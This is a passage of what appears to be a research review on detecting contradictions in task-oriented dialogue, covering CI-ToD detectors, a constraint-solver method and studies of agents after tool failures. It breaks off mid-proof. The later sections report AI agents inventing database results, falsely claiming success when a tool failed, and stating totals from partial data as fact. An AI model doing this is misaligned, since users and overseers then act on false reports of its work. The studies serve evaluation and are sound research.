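Researchers can use a reliable detector to measure how often a dialogue system contradicts itself, without paying people to read the replies. Qin and colleagues tested this on replies from four systems: Mem2Seq, GLMP, DF-Net and DDMN. For each system, they compared BART's predictions with the share of replies that people judged contradictory, and found a correlation of 0.9.

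Four systems are too few to establish this. Assuming roughly normal data, two unrelated measures would show a correlation of 0.9 or higher by chance about one time in twenty, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to almost 1. Even a true correlation of 0.9 would only mean that the detector ranks whole systems well. It could still be wrong about many individual replies, as BART is on the benchmark itself.

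### Detectors that share information between labels

A reply about the wrong place usually contradicts several things at once, so one label helps predict the others. Training BART on all three labels together instead of separately raised its overall accuracy from 45.0% to 51.3%.

*CGIM* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) made this exchange explicit. Its detector uses the language model BERT to represent the reply paired with the user's query, with the history, and with the table. Attention layers then pass information between these three representations in a cycle, so that the history guides the judgement about the query, the query guides the one about the table, and the table guides the one about the history. Two rounds of this cycle worked best.

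CGIM reached 56.3%, against 50.0% for BERT trained on the three labels together without these layers. Removing any one of the three links lowered the score to between 49.4% and 52.1%. Replacing the links with ordinary layers with the same number of parameters lowered it to 50.7%, so the gain came from the exchange and not from a larger network.

The exchange may work partly because so many replies in CI-ToD have two or three labels. A detector can learn which labels tend to occur together, but the people and the script that altered the replies partly determined those combinations. Nobody has shown that the same combinations are typical of replies from a working system.

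*A plug-and-play adapter for consistency identification in task-oriented dialogue systems* (Ding, Yang and Lin, 2024) introduced PPA, a component that integrates the KB into a detector's reasoning, and reported a score of 59.2%. *MPFToD* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) addressed the shortage of conversations that come with a database. It split the task into three modules and pretrained them on large collections of dialogues without a database. The modules learned to match replies to queries, to judge consistency with the history and to fill in hidden parts of a KB. The score rose to 61.0%, the highest of the detectors discussed here. The paper's abstract compares this with CGIM's 56.3%, although PPA had already scored higher.

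### GPT-4o as a detector

All these detectors need labelled training data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency Identification in Task-oriented Dialogue Through Multi-Agent Collaboration*, instead gave general language models only a definition of each contradiction and asked for a verdict. Their system, MAC-CIToD, runs the model as three agents, one for each kind. After a first round of separate answers, the agents share their labels and answer again. The researchers tried three ways of linking them:

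- Full connection: each agent sees all three labels from the first round, including its own.
- Cycle connection: each agent sees one label, with QI passed to the HI agent, HI to the KBI agent and KBI to the QI agent.
- Central connection: one agent sees the labels of both others, and those two see each other's.

| Detector | QI F1 | HI F1 | KBI F1 | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGIM | 0.764 | 0.567 | 0.772 | 56.3 |
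| PPA | 0.772 | 0.624 | 0.781 | 59.2 |
| MPFToD | – | – | – | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o, full connection | 0.886 | 0.550 | 0.835 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o, cycle connection | 0.910 | 0.582 | 0.840 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o, central connection | 0.904 | 0.629 | 0.831 | 58.4 |

Wang and colleagues write that GPT-4o with the central connection "comprehensively surpasses" PPA. It leads on all three F1 scores, by 0.13 for QI, 0.05 for KBI and only 0.005 for HI. But its overall accuracy is 0.8 points below that of PPA and 2.6 points below that of MPFToD, which they don't include in their comparison. In the abstract, they more accurately claim a lead on "most metrics".

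A detector can lead on every F1 score and still have a lower overall accuracy if its mistakes are spread over more replies. A rough calculation suggests that this happened here. If a detector raises as many false alarms as it misses contradictions, its errors on a label come to

errors per reply = 2 × (share of replies with the label) × (1 − F1)

For PPA and QI, this gives 2 × 0.485 × 0.228 = 0.22. Over all three labels, PPA makes about 61 errors per 100 replies and GPT-4o about 43, but they get nearly the same number of replies wrong (41 and 42). PPA therefore tends to make several mistakes on the same reply, whereas GPT-4o usually makes one, perhaps because separate agents judge the three labels. Reversing the direction of CGIM's circle had a milder effect of the same kind, raising all three F1 scores but slightly lowering overall accuracy.

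Neither measure quite fits the most obvious use of a detector, which is to stop a bad reply before the user sees it. For that purpose, the detector only has to flag that something is wrong, even if it mistakes QI for HI. None of the four standard scores measures this simpler judgement.

The differences among the best detectors are also small for a test of this size. With 318 replies, a score near 60% has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points, and a difference of 0.8 points corresponds to two or three replies, so it is unclear whether PPA, MPFToD or GPT-4o is the best detector. The gap of more than 30 points to human performance is much too large to be due to chance.

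Letting the agents share labels clearly helped GPT-4o, which had an overall accuracy of 48.4% after the first round. The HI agent benefited most from seeing the other two labels, which raised its F1 from 0.537 to 0.629. When it also saw its own earlier answer, its F1 was only 0.550. Wang and colleagues suggest that the redundant information misled the model. No single way of linking the agents was best for every model. The central connection gave GPT-4o its best overall accuracy, but it gave Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, its worst, at 33.3%, slightly below the accuracy of the imaginary program that always answers "consistent".

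The design of the agents may also lower the KBI scores. According to the paper, the KBI agent receives the table and the reply but not the conversation. If the reply is "it is 5 miles away", the agent can't determine which row to check, and the other agents' yes-or-no labels don't identify the row.

### Newer models

The general language models in these comparisons all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores probably understate what current models can do. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 sets of contradictory statements about where objects lie on a fictional map. GPT-4o detected the contradiction in 15% of cases, while o4-mini, which reasons step by step before answering, detected it in 99%. The task requires a model to compare statements and see that they cannot all be true, though it involves no conversation or customer.

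Reasoning may help less when the difficulty is in the language. *FLUKE* (2025) made small changes to the wording of dialogues from DECODE and checked whether models still gave the right answer. On average, reasoning models were no more robust than other large language models. Every model had serious trouble with negation, and most seemed to rely on whether the last turn shared words with the earlier ones. A detector that relies on shared words could easily confuse "there is a road block near Valero" with "there is no road block near Valero".

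A detector's input can matter more than the choice of model. *VISTA* (2025) breaks a conversation into individual claims and checks them one at a time. In a test on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues, adding the full conversation to the checking step raised GPT-4o's F1 by 9.3 points and GPT-5's by 61.2, mainly because the models found contradictions they had previously missed. A strong model may therefore fail to detect HI because its input is incomplete, and in that case a stronger model will not help.

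### Planted and generated contradictions

A detector that does well on contradictions written on purpose may do badly on those a system produces by itself. The best evidence comes from chat. In *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems*, Sato, Akama and colleagues (2024) had eight chat systems, including ChatGPT, answer follow-up questions about something they had supposedly said earlier. People then judged the answers, giving a collection of about 10,500 contradictory replies and 17,300 consistent ones. The researchers trained one detector on the human-written contradictions in DECODE and another on their own collection.

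| Test replies | Trained on human-written contradictions | Trained on generated contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| written by people | 95.2% correct | 84.2% correct |
| generated by chat systems | 54.0% to 65.5% correct | 69.0% to 80.0% correct |

Half of the test replies were contradictory, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector trained on human writing was therefore nearly perfect on one kind of contradiction and close to guessing on the other. The second detector was trained without any replies from the system under test, so its success did not come merely from recognising that system's style.

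People can see differences between contradictions written on purpose and those generated by systems. For seven of the eight systems, at least 8% of the contradictory replies also contradicted themselves, for instance by saying that the speaker had been to a place before and that it was in a country they had never visited. None of 200 contradictions written by people did this. Generated contradictions were also more ambiguous. When one judge saw a contradiction in a reply, the other two agreed in 78.4% of cases for replies written by people, but in only 30.4% for replies generated by systems.

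CI-ToD's replies may be closer to real errors in one respect, because its script puts a value from one row into a statement about another, as dialogue systems do. But the script picks the value at random, while the retrieval experiments described earlier suggest that systems mainly confuse similar records. An address from an unrelated row is probably easier to spot than one from the row of a nearly identical hotel.

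A detector can also learn to recognise the rewriting instead of the contradiction. Welleck and colleagues checked for this by training a classifier on only one sentence of each pair, which is not enough to tell whether the two conflict. It labelled 51.5% of the pairs correctly, compared with 35.0% for always giving the most common label, so individual sentences did contain some clues to the label. The best model that saw both sentences reached 92.5%. Qin and colleagues report no test in which a detector sees only the reply, so it is unclear how much such clues contribute to the CI-ToD scores.

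### From detector errors to causes

CI-ToD's motivating example is a real error by DF-Net, one of the best end-to-end systems at the time. In a conversation about a Whole Foods store, DF-Net gave the address of a restaurant called Mandarin Roots. The paper attributes this to neural networks being black boxes that are hard to control. Its benchmark doesn't test that explanation, because people and a script produced the contradictions, so their causes are already known.

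The three error types also suggest plausible causes of contradictions. If long tables, long conversations and unclear references confuse a detector, they may also confuse the system that writes the reply, since both have to work out that "the address" means the Tai Pan restaurant's. But the detector's errors don't show that dialogue systems often make the same mistakes, or that these mistakes cause the contradictions they produce. A detector may struggle with subtle contradictions that systems rarely generate.

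Conclusions about the detectors themselves are better supported when an experiment changed one thing and kept the rest the same. Such experiments indicate that BART needs the conversation as input, that CGIM performs better with its links, and that GPT-4o's HI agent performs better when it is given the other labels.

If the model that wrote the replies is also used as the detector, its successes can reveal more about causes than its failures. If a model states the wrong address and then, given the same table and conversation, recognises that the address is wrong, it was able to find the right one, so the fault must lie in how it wrote the reply. Such a case would resemble those in which Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe found the right pairing inside a model that had answered wrongly, except that the evidence would come from the model's outputs. CI-ToD cannot provide this comparison, because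 none of the models tested on it wrote the replies.

Detectors can reduce contradictions even if nobody knows the cause. Welleck and colleagues used their detector to lower the ranking of candidate replies that contradicted a chat system's assigned character. On a test about possessions, such as pets, the top-ranked reply was a contradiction in 9.0% of cases, down from 32.5%. The detector would work equally well whether the system had misread its character description or ignored it, so this result doesn't favour either explanation.

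Qin and colleagues validated their metric on replies from four systems. These replies are the most useful for finding causes, because the systems generated them and people judged them. One could check whether a system's contradictory replies came with longer tables or more references than its consistent ones, but the paper uses the replies only to calculate the correlation between the metric and human judgements. Labruna and colleagues did analyse errors, using a constraint solver instead of a trained detector, in dialogues that a language model had filled in.

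## Checking model-written dialogues with a constraint solver

The detectors tested on CI-ToD are all neural networks, so it is often unclear why they misjudge a reply. In July 2026, Labruna and colleagues published a different method, which translates a conversation and its KB into logical constraints. A conventional program called a constraint solver then checks whether the two agree. They also used the solver to grade conversations that language models had partly written. The models did badly, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the KB and the knowledge stored in the models' parameters.

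### Constraint satisfaction problems

A constraint satisfaction problem consists of variables, a set of possible values for each variable (its domain), and constraints on which values can occur together. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking a constraint.

The handbook of MiniZinc, the modelling language that Labruna's group used, starts with the problem of colouring a map of Australia. The variables are the seven states and territories, the values are three colours, and neighbours must have different colours. Western Australia, the Northern Territory and South Australia all border one another, so they need three different colours, and with only two there would be no solution. The three colours can be assigned to these regions in six ways, and each of the other mainland regions then has only one colour left. Tasmania has no neighbours and can take any colour, which makes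 6 × 3 = 18 solutions.

A solver searches systematically for a solution. It tries a value for one variable, rules out the values this makes impossible for the others, and goes back to change an earlier choice when some variable has no values left. On a small problem it can check every possibility, so if it finds no solution, none exists.

The variables are the words in a conversation that refer to the KB. Some are slot values, such as "cheap", and others are counts of records, such as the "three" in "three restaurants". The conversation is consistent if these words form one of the solutions.

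### The six constraint patterns

Labruna and colleagues use six patterns, which they apply to each conversation to get its actual constraints.

| Pattern | Type | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | linguistic | a value belongs to the same slot as the original one, so that nobody looks for a restaurant "in the expensive" |
| C2 | dialogic | words that refer to the same value match throughout the conversation |
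| C3 | dialogic | values of the same slot within one turn differ, as in "Italian, Indian or Chinese" |
| C4 | domain | if a turn says that there are no such records, the KB has none |
| C5 | domain | if a turn says that such records exist, the KB has at least one |
| C6 | domain | if a turn gives a number of records, the KB has exactly that many |

For the sentence "There are x₁ restaurants serving x₂ food", C6 becomes

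|{i ∈ KB : food of i = x₂}| = x₁

where the left side is the number of rows with that cuisine.

C1 mainly prevents nonsense. C2 covers both QI and HI because it treats the user's latest request like any other part of the conversation. The domain constraints correspond to KBI.

Such simple rules are sometimes too lenient or too strict. In the paper's example for C5, the system says it has "many" restaurants of some kind, but a single row satisfies the constraint. C3 would reject "Taberna is cheap and Beirut is cheap too", even if both statements were true.

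### A worked example

The paper's main example has a KB of three restaurants:

| Name | Area | Food | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taberna | centre | Spanish | cheap |
| Espana | centre | Spanish | moderate |
| Beirut | centre | Lebanese | cheap |

A user asks for a Spanish restaurant. The system answers that there are three, one cheap and the other moderate, and asks which price range the user prefers. The user wants a cheap Spanish restaurant in any area. The system replies, "Beirut is cheap and serves Lebanese food," and offers to give the location.

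This conversation has eleven variables. "Three" breaks C6, because only two rows have Spanish food. "Lebanese" breaks C2, because the user asked for Spanish food both times.

"Beirut" violates no constraint at first, because the KB contains a cheap Lebanese restaurant with that name. It becomes wrong only when someone corrects "Lebanese" to "Spanish", because the reply then says that Beirut serves Spanish food. No row in the KB supports this, so the reply violates C5. The only cheap Spanish restaurant is Taberna.

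The smallest repair therefore takes three changes: "three" to "two", "Lebanese" to "Spanish", and "Beirut" to "Taberna". Keeping the last reply and making the user ask for Lebanese food instead would require changing the number and all three earlier mentions of "Spanish", and the KB would still lack a moderately priced Lebanese restaurant to match the system's first reply.

In CI-ToD's terms, the first reply is KBI and the second is both QI and HI. A CI-ToD detector would output only these labels. The solver also identifies the wrong words and suggests replacements, but it doesn't rewrite the sentences around them.

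### Validation on altered conversations

Labruna and colleagues tested the method on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ 2.3, each with its own small KB. Half were consistent with their KB, and the researchers had randomly changed slot values in the rest to contradict it. The solver had to classify each conversation as consistent or inconsistent.

| Source of the variables | Correct verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
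| human annotation, whole conversation | 91.6 |
| human annotation, each turn checked separately | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation | 75.9 |
| random guessing | 50.0 |

The solver's reasoning is exact, so any errors must come from the translation into variables and constraints. Even with human annotation, about nine of the 108 verdicts were wrong. Checking each turn separately is worse because some contradictions span several turns. For example, the error in "Beirut is cheap and serves Lebanese food" is visible only when one compares the reply with the user's request.

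The version with GPT-4o is the only one that works without human labels. It got 26 conversations wrong, mainly because GPT-4o did not extract the variables correctly. The second of its two prompts also limits GPT-4o to areas, cuisines and price ranges, so the solver would miss a false address such as "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct". With 108 conversations, the 95% margin of error for this version is about 8 points, which is too large to tell whether it is really worse than checking turns separately.

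The 91.6% probably overstates how well the method would do on real errors. The researchers chose alterations that would break KB constraints, which the solver checks. They also used the solver and manual inspection to clean the consistent half, removing the roughly 10% of sampled conversations that turned out to be inconsistent. In doing so, they may also have removed some conversations that would have caused false alarms.

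The paper attributes this 10% to annotation errors, which other audits have also found in MultiWOZ. The variables come from the labels, so a wrong label can make a consistent conversation look inconsistent. The figure therefore does not necessarily mean that the crowd workers contradicted their database in one conversation out of ten.

### Filling in the blanks

In an earlier study, *Are you a Good Assistant?* (2024), the same group asked open models to write whole dialogues based on a KB. Labruna and colleagues report that the study found up to 59% misalignment with the KB per dialogue.

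The 2026 experiment gave the models less freedom. It used 950 MultiWOZ conversations from several domains, with blanks in place of the slot values. Each model received a conversation and a KB, and had to fill every blank using only information from the KB, without changing anything else. The solver then checked the result.

The paper reports two scores. Global consistency accuracy (GCA) is the share of conversations that satisfy every constraint:

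GCA = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ Satisfies(Aᵢ, Cⱼ)

N is the number of conversations and Aᵢ is the set of values the model put into conversation i. Satisfies is 1 if these values respect constraint Cⱼ and 0 if they don't, so one broken constraint makes the product 0.

Variable consistency accuracy (VCA) gives credit for each blank. For every conversation, the evaluation finds the solution most similar to the model's version and counts the blanks on which the two agree:

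VCA = (1/M) Σᵢ |correct blanks in conversation i|

M is the total number of blanks. The Beirut conversation would score 0 on the first measure and 8 out of 11 on the second.

| Method | GCA (%) | VCA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| random value from the KB | 1 | 2 |
| random value of the right slot | 1 | 12 |
| most frequent value in the KB | 1 | 11 |
| most frequent value of the right slot | 6 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3 | 8 |
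| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 11 | 37 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 41 |
| o1 | 14 | 42 |

GCA is a strict measure because the average conversation has 9.8 blanks. A model that had an 82% chance of filling each blank correctly, with unrelated errors, would get only 14% of conversations entirely right. GPT-4o filled just 41% of the blanks correctly, so its errors must cluster, with some conversations entirely right and many others mostly wrong.

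Llama-3.1 8B filled fewer blanks correctly than a program that always inserts the most frequent value of the right slot, and fewer even than one that picks a random value of that slot. But the programs had an advantage, because they were given the slot for each blank, which the models had to infer from the sentence.

### Blanks that no model could fill correctly

One of the paper's examples shows how hard the task can be. The KB lists two restaurants, Mario and Napoli, both Italian. The user wants a certain kind of food, and the system answers that there are no such restaurants. The user then asks for the phone number of a restaurant of another kind, and the system provides one.

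The model wrote "Italian" in the first two blanks, so the system falsely says there are no Italian restaurants. C4 requires a cuisine that is not in the KB, such as Chinese, but the instructions allow only cuisines in the KB, and Italian is the only one there.

For the second request, the model wrote that the user wanted the phone number of a "cheap" restaurant. C1 requires a value from the same slot as in the original conversation, but the model never sees that conversation. If the original user named a cuisine at this point, "cheap" counts as an error even though the request is sensible.

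The example also shows that the model has to invent the user's side of the conversation. It must choose a request that makes all the later sentences true, including the denials, whereas a system serving a real customer only has to answer the customer's request truthfully. Even o1, which reasons before it answers, did no better than GPT-4o on whole conversations, perhaps because part of the difficulty comes from rules that the models are not given.

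Some conversations may have no solution, which could explain why the paper's counts of conversations by number of solutions add up to 744, not 950. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but in an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue Consistency through Constraint Satisfaction*, 56 of the 131 restaurant conversations had no solution. GPT-3.5 scored zero on all 56. The researchers reasoned that a model should leave the blanks in such conversations empty or use values from outside the KB, but their prompt told it to fill them from the KB.

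A conversation can lack a solution because its KB has too little variety. In the 2024 experiment, each KB had one relevant restaurant and up to eight random ones. If a turn offers a choice of two cuisines and the KB has only one, no filling satisfies C3. The patterns can also conflict. Read literally, C2 requires the two mentions of "cheap" in "Taberna is cheap and Beirut is cheap too" to match, while C3 requires them to differ.

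The 206 missing conversations fit this explanation. They average 14.0 blanks each, compared with 8.6 for the others, and more blanks mean more constraints that can conflict. If all 206 scored zero, one can recalculate GPT-4o's results for the remaining 744.

| Conversations | GCA (%) | VCA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 in 2024, all 131 | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 in 2024, the 75 with a solution | 27 | 56 |
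| GPT-4o in 2026, all 950 | 14 | 41 |
| GPT-4o in 2026, the other 744, if the missing ones scored zero | 18 | 59 |

On this assumption, GPT-4o still failed on more than four fifths of the conversations that had a solution, but it correctly filled well over half of the blanks in those conversations.

Labruna and colleagues also write that models do better when a conversation has more solutions. In the 2024 data, VCA rose steadily from 48% for conversations with one solution to 70% for those with more than 100. This rise is partly automatic, because the more solutions there are, the more likely one is to be close to what the model wrote. GCA was 31% for conversations with one solution, 22% for the two middle groups and 36% for those with more than 100. Each group had only 14 to 27 conversations, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

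### The effect of removing constraints

To find out which constraints cause the most trouble, the researchers recalculated the scores with some of them switched off.

| Constraints removed | GCA (%) | VCA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| any one of C1 to C5 | 15 | 42 to 46 |
| C6 (exact number of records) | 21 | 48 |
| C2 and C3 (dialogic) | 15 | 45 |
| C4, C5 and C6 (domain) | 23 | 56 |

C6 clearly matters most. Without it, GCA rises from about 14% to 21%, so roughly 7% of the conversations fail only because a number doesn't match the KB. C6 also affects 46% of the blanks, compared with 3% for C4, so it has more opportunity to cause failures. The paper ranks C1 second, but the other single constraints score almost the same.

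The two most important rows of this table have the same scores for C6 and for the domain constraints, to two decimal places, as those in the 2024 paper, although that study tested GPT-3.5 on far fewer conversations. This could be a coincidence, but it would be unwise to count the two studies as independent confirmation.

Labruna and colleagues conclude that the inconsistencies mainly concern the KB, but 77% of the conversations still fail with all three domain constraints switched off. Apart from a few that may have no solution even then, these must break a linguistic or dialogic constraint, for instance by putting a price where the original had a cuisine, or by changing the cuisine halfway through. Removing only the dialogic constraints barely reduces the failures, because most of these conversations also break other constraints. The typical failed conversation therefore has several kinds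 of error, and this experiment cannot show which came first.

### Memory, counting and reading the table

The paper's explanation, parametric memory, may account for some of the errors, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers did not compare facts the models had memorized with facts they hadn't. The paper also doesn't report how many of the wrong values were absent from the KB, which would have helped to distinguish errors caused by memory from misreadings of the KB. The 2024 paper interpreted very similar results differently, suggesting that models may not use the KB they receive effectively.

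Some errors could be specific to this test, because a model that had memorized a MultiWOZ conversation might restore the original values even when the new KB doesn't support them. Repeating the test with newly written conversations would show how often this happens.

If anything, the ablation result is evidence against memory as the explanation. A model can't have learned in training how many rows match a request in a KB that the researchers built for one conversation. It has to count them, and it can miscount even when the whole list is in its input.

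Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked seven open models to count lists of 3 to 15 items. On lists of common words, the models were right 30% to 86% of the time. Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten words correctly but only 5% of the lists of eleven, because it tends to replace an odd number with a nearby even one. When the models were wrong, a simple classifier could still recover the true count from their activations in 85% to 96% of cases. So the models had usually encoded the right number but failed to output it, much like the models that Ravulapalli and colleagues found to encode a correct pairing without using it.

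Counting a list and finding an item in it are also separate abilities. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a newer model, counted lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. But when asked for, say, the third letter from the end of a 20-letter list, it was right only 16.1% of the time. A wrong count in a reply is therefore poor evidence that a model would also give the wrong address.

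The scores for GPT-4o and o1 probably understate how well current agents would do. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones should break C6 less often if they count better. Counting the rows that match a request is harder than counting a whole list, though, so the improvement may be smaller than Zhang's results suggest. Many agents also don't need to count, because the database can return the number of matches along with the records.

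An earlier experiment by the same three researchers, in which a model wrote ordinary replies, gives a better indication of the cause. *Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems through Function Calling* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2025) compared two ways to supply the KB to Llama-3.1 8B, the model that later filled only 8% of the blanks correctly. In one, the prompt contained the whole restaurant table. In the other, the system extracted the user's criteria and called a function that returned only the matching rows. A human evaluator then checked every reply that referred to the KB.

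| Size of the KB | Accurate replies, whole KB in the prompt (%) | Accurate replies, matching rows only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original | 65.2 | 83.3 |
| doubled | 61.5 | 81.6 |
| tripled | 54.9 | 80.2 |

Llama's parametric memory was the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain why accuracy differed by 18 points with the original KB and 25 points with the tripled one. A long table could make the right row harder to find, or make interference from memory more likely. Part of the gain may also come from the function-calling version's instructions for handling searches that returned nothing or too many results.

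The types of error favour the first explanation. With the original KB in the prompt, the system failed 31 times to find a restaurant that the user had named and 20 times to find one that matched the user's criteria, although the restaurants were in the table. It gave wrong details about a restaurant 7 times and made up a name 6 times. Made-up names are the errors most likely to come from memory, and they were the smallest of these groups. None of the errors was a wrong number of restaurants, and Labruna and colleagues recorded only three errors of that kind across all six conditions. The constraint that mattered most in the fill-in test therefore hardly mattered when the model wrote its own replies.

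## Experiments that change what the database returns

Llama-3.1 8B gave more accurate replies when a function returned only the matching rows, so a system's errors depend partly on what its database returns. Two experiments from 2026 studied this directly by keeping the user's request the same and changing the database's answer. In one, published in June, the search failed or returned the wrong kind of record. In the other, published in November, the search worked but did not always show that a second record also fitted the request.

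### Searches that fail

Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, took the user's opening request from test dialogues in MultiWOZ and SGD and supplied one of four database answers:

- Clean: a valid result.
- Empty: no matching records.
- Wrong domain: records of another kind, such as restaurants for a user who wants a hotel.
- Error: a timeout or a message that the service is unavailable.

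Each database answer was paired with 100 dialogues from each dataset. Six open models, each with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, replied under three system prompts. The plain prompt included the database's answer without comment. A second prompt told the model to admit failures and not to make anything up. The guided prompt gave a separate instruction for each database status and prohibited invented venue names, booking references and confirmations.

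| Database's answer | MultiWOZ, plain (%) | MultiWOZ, guided (%) | SGD, plain (%) | SGD, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| empty | 34.3 | 26.3 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| wrong domain | 47.8 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 17.0 |
| error | 39.7 | 14.2 | 29.0 | 14.0 |
| average of the three failures | 40.6 | 20.4 | 27.7 | 16.3 |

The percentages are the share of replies with an invented result, averaged over the six models. The paper's abstract gives lower figures, saying that models with the plain prompt hallucinate on 30.5% of failure turns on MultiWOZ. That number only fits if the average includes the clean searches, where nothing went wrong:

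(34.3 + 47.8 + 39.7 + 0) / 4 = 30.5

Over the three search failures alone, about 41% of replies contain an invention. The guided prompt lowers this to about 20%, not the reported 15.3%. The rate still halves because the extra zero lowers both reported averages by the same proportion.

The guided prompt helped most when the database returned an error, where it removed almost two thirds of the inventions on MultiWOZ, and least when the database returned no results, where it removed less than a quarter. Under the guided prompt, empty results had the highest rate of inventions in both datasets. The paper calls wrong-domain results the hardest case, which is true of the plain prompt but not the guided one.

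The effect also depended on the model. For failed searches alone, DeepSeek-R1's rate on MultiWOZ fell from about 50% to 8%. Phi-3's rate fell from about 59% to 47% on MultiWOZ but rose from about 43% to 49% on SGD. On both datasets, Phi-3 invented less under the second prompt than under the guided one.

A program flagged replies as containing inventions by matching text patterns, and it probably flagged some harmless ones. Nine people also checked 60 of the replies to failed searches for explicit false claims about a booking or a database result. They found such claims in six replies (10%), whereas the program flagged 21% to 30% on average over the three prompts. The difference is clearest for empty results, where the raters found no false claims in 19 replies. If a quarter of such replies contained one, the chance of finding none in 19 would be 0.75¹⁹, or about 0.4%. The ranking of the prompts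 is more reliable than the rates, since the raters found four false claims under the plain prompt, two under the second and none under the guided one.

The single rate also mixes different kinds of error. If the search finds no Italian restaurant and the agent recommends one anyway, the reply contradicts the database (KBI). If the search returns restaurants and the agent offers one to a user who wants a hotel, the reply matches the database but contradicts the request (QI). After a timeout, the agent has no data to contradict, so a made-up name is merely unsupported. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for training detectors, gives separate labels to answers that contradict a tool's result and answers that add something the result doesn't support.

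The experiment stops after one reply, so it cannot show whether an invention leads to further errors in later turns.

### Failures with and without an error message

Other studies from autumn 2026 inject faults into different models' tools, and they disagree about how models respond when a tool plainly reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool always failed. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without warning that it might be unreliable, or if it blamed a nonexistent rule or limitation.

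When the tool reported an error, none of the replies was dishonest. When it reported success but returned nothing usable, 8.1% of replies were dishonest if the result was empty and 45.3% if it was "[REDACTED]", which the model sometimes passed on as if it were the answer.

Models invented information after 40% of errors in one study and after none in the other. Pattern matching may explain part of this gap, and model size may explain more of it, because Sethi and colleagues also saw higher rates in smaller models. The requests also differ. A model can easily generate a plausible hotel in Cambridge, the city in most MultiWOZ dialogues, but it has no basis for guessing the balance of a fictional account.

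Larger and newer models also misreport visible failures when the user presses for an answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because an attachment was missing. People judged that 22.8% of the replies falsely claimed success. The rate was 34.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Across the first three models tested, including these two, it was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice between given options and close to zero when the request was neutral. The demanding and neutral tasks also differed in content, so the wording may not be the only cause.

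An agent is more likely to miss a fault that comes without an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into longer tasks and recorded whether agents treated the result as a problem. The agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of trials with no fault, so the 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the wrong value. Instructing agents to check each result made no difference.

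Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found a similar pattern with real files and databases. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended with a false answer stated as fact. When the system denied permission, 15.3% ended that way, and in 78.1% the agent failed honestly. In one run, an agent read half of the rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, which matched the rows it had read but not the full table's total of $48,750.

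Requiring the model to report a status worked better than general requests for care. Sethi and colleagues required the model to begin each answer with a line declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED, and the share of dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. An instruction to check the result, without that line, lowered it only to 6.5%. Zhu and colleagues found that a form with fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced false claims of success to 0.8%, while a plain request for transparency reduced them to 9.3%. But every tool call in both studies failed, so a model that always declared failure would have got a perfect score for honesty. The results therefore do not show whether these instructions also make agents reject good data.

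In *When Users Are Happy but Agents Are Wrong*, Shourya, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe "Hallucination Fallback", in which a tool times out or returns nothing, the agent makes up an answer, and the user believes it. Language models wrote the scripts for this and the benchmark's 25 other situations, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents behave this way, although researchers sometimes cite it as evidence that agents invent answers after failed searches.

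Shourya and colleagues measured whether automatic evaluators detect such errors. When the user in the script was satisfied despite a mistake, an evaluator designed to estimate user satisfaction detected at most 2% of the cases, and the best method detected 70%. A company that judges its agent by whether customers seem happy would therefore miss most of these errors.

### When an agent may act

The November experiment concerns searches that succeed but return incomplete results. Suppose a traveller called Sophia Silva wants her flight cancelled. The agent searches for her name and gets back one reservation and a note that there are two matches in total. If the agent cancels that reservation, it may cancel a different Sophia Silva's flight.

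Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for such cases. A request rests on claims that the user takes for granted, here that only one reservation fits the name. The agent may act only if each claim meets one of three conditions:

- Seen: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- Answered: the agent asked, and the user settled the matter or explicitly authorised the action.
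- Disclosed: the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

In symbols, let σ be the set of database states that could have produced what the agent observed, and let a claim φ be the set of states in which it is true. The agent may take action a if, for every claim φ behind it,

σ ⊆ φ  or  φ ∈ Qₐ ∩ Vₐ  or  φ ∈ Dₐ

Qₐ contains the claims the agent put to the user as open questions, Vₐ contains the claims the user then authorised or decided in favour of the action, and Dₐ contains the claims the agent disclosed in time. If the count is two, σ contains only states with two reservations, and the claim is false in all of them. The agent therefore has to ask, unless someone can reverse the cancellation.

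An agent cannot meet this standard selectively if its searches hide the second record. Let w be a database with one matching reservation and w′ one with two, and let α be the probability that the agent acts before it asks the user anything. Zhao and colleagues prove that

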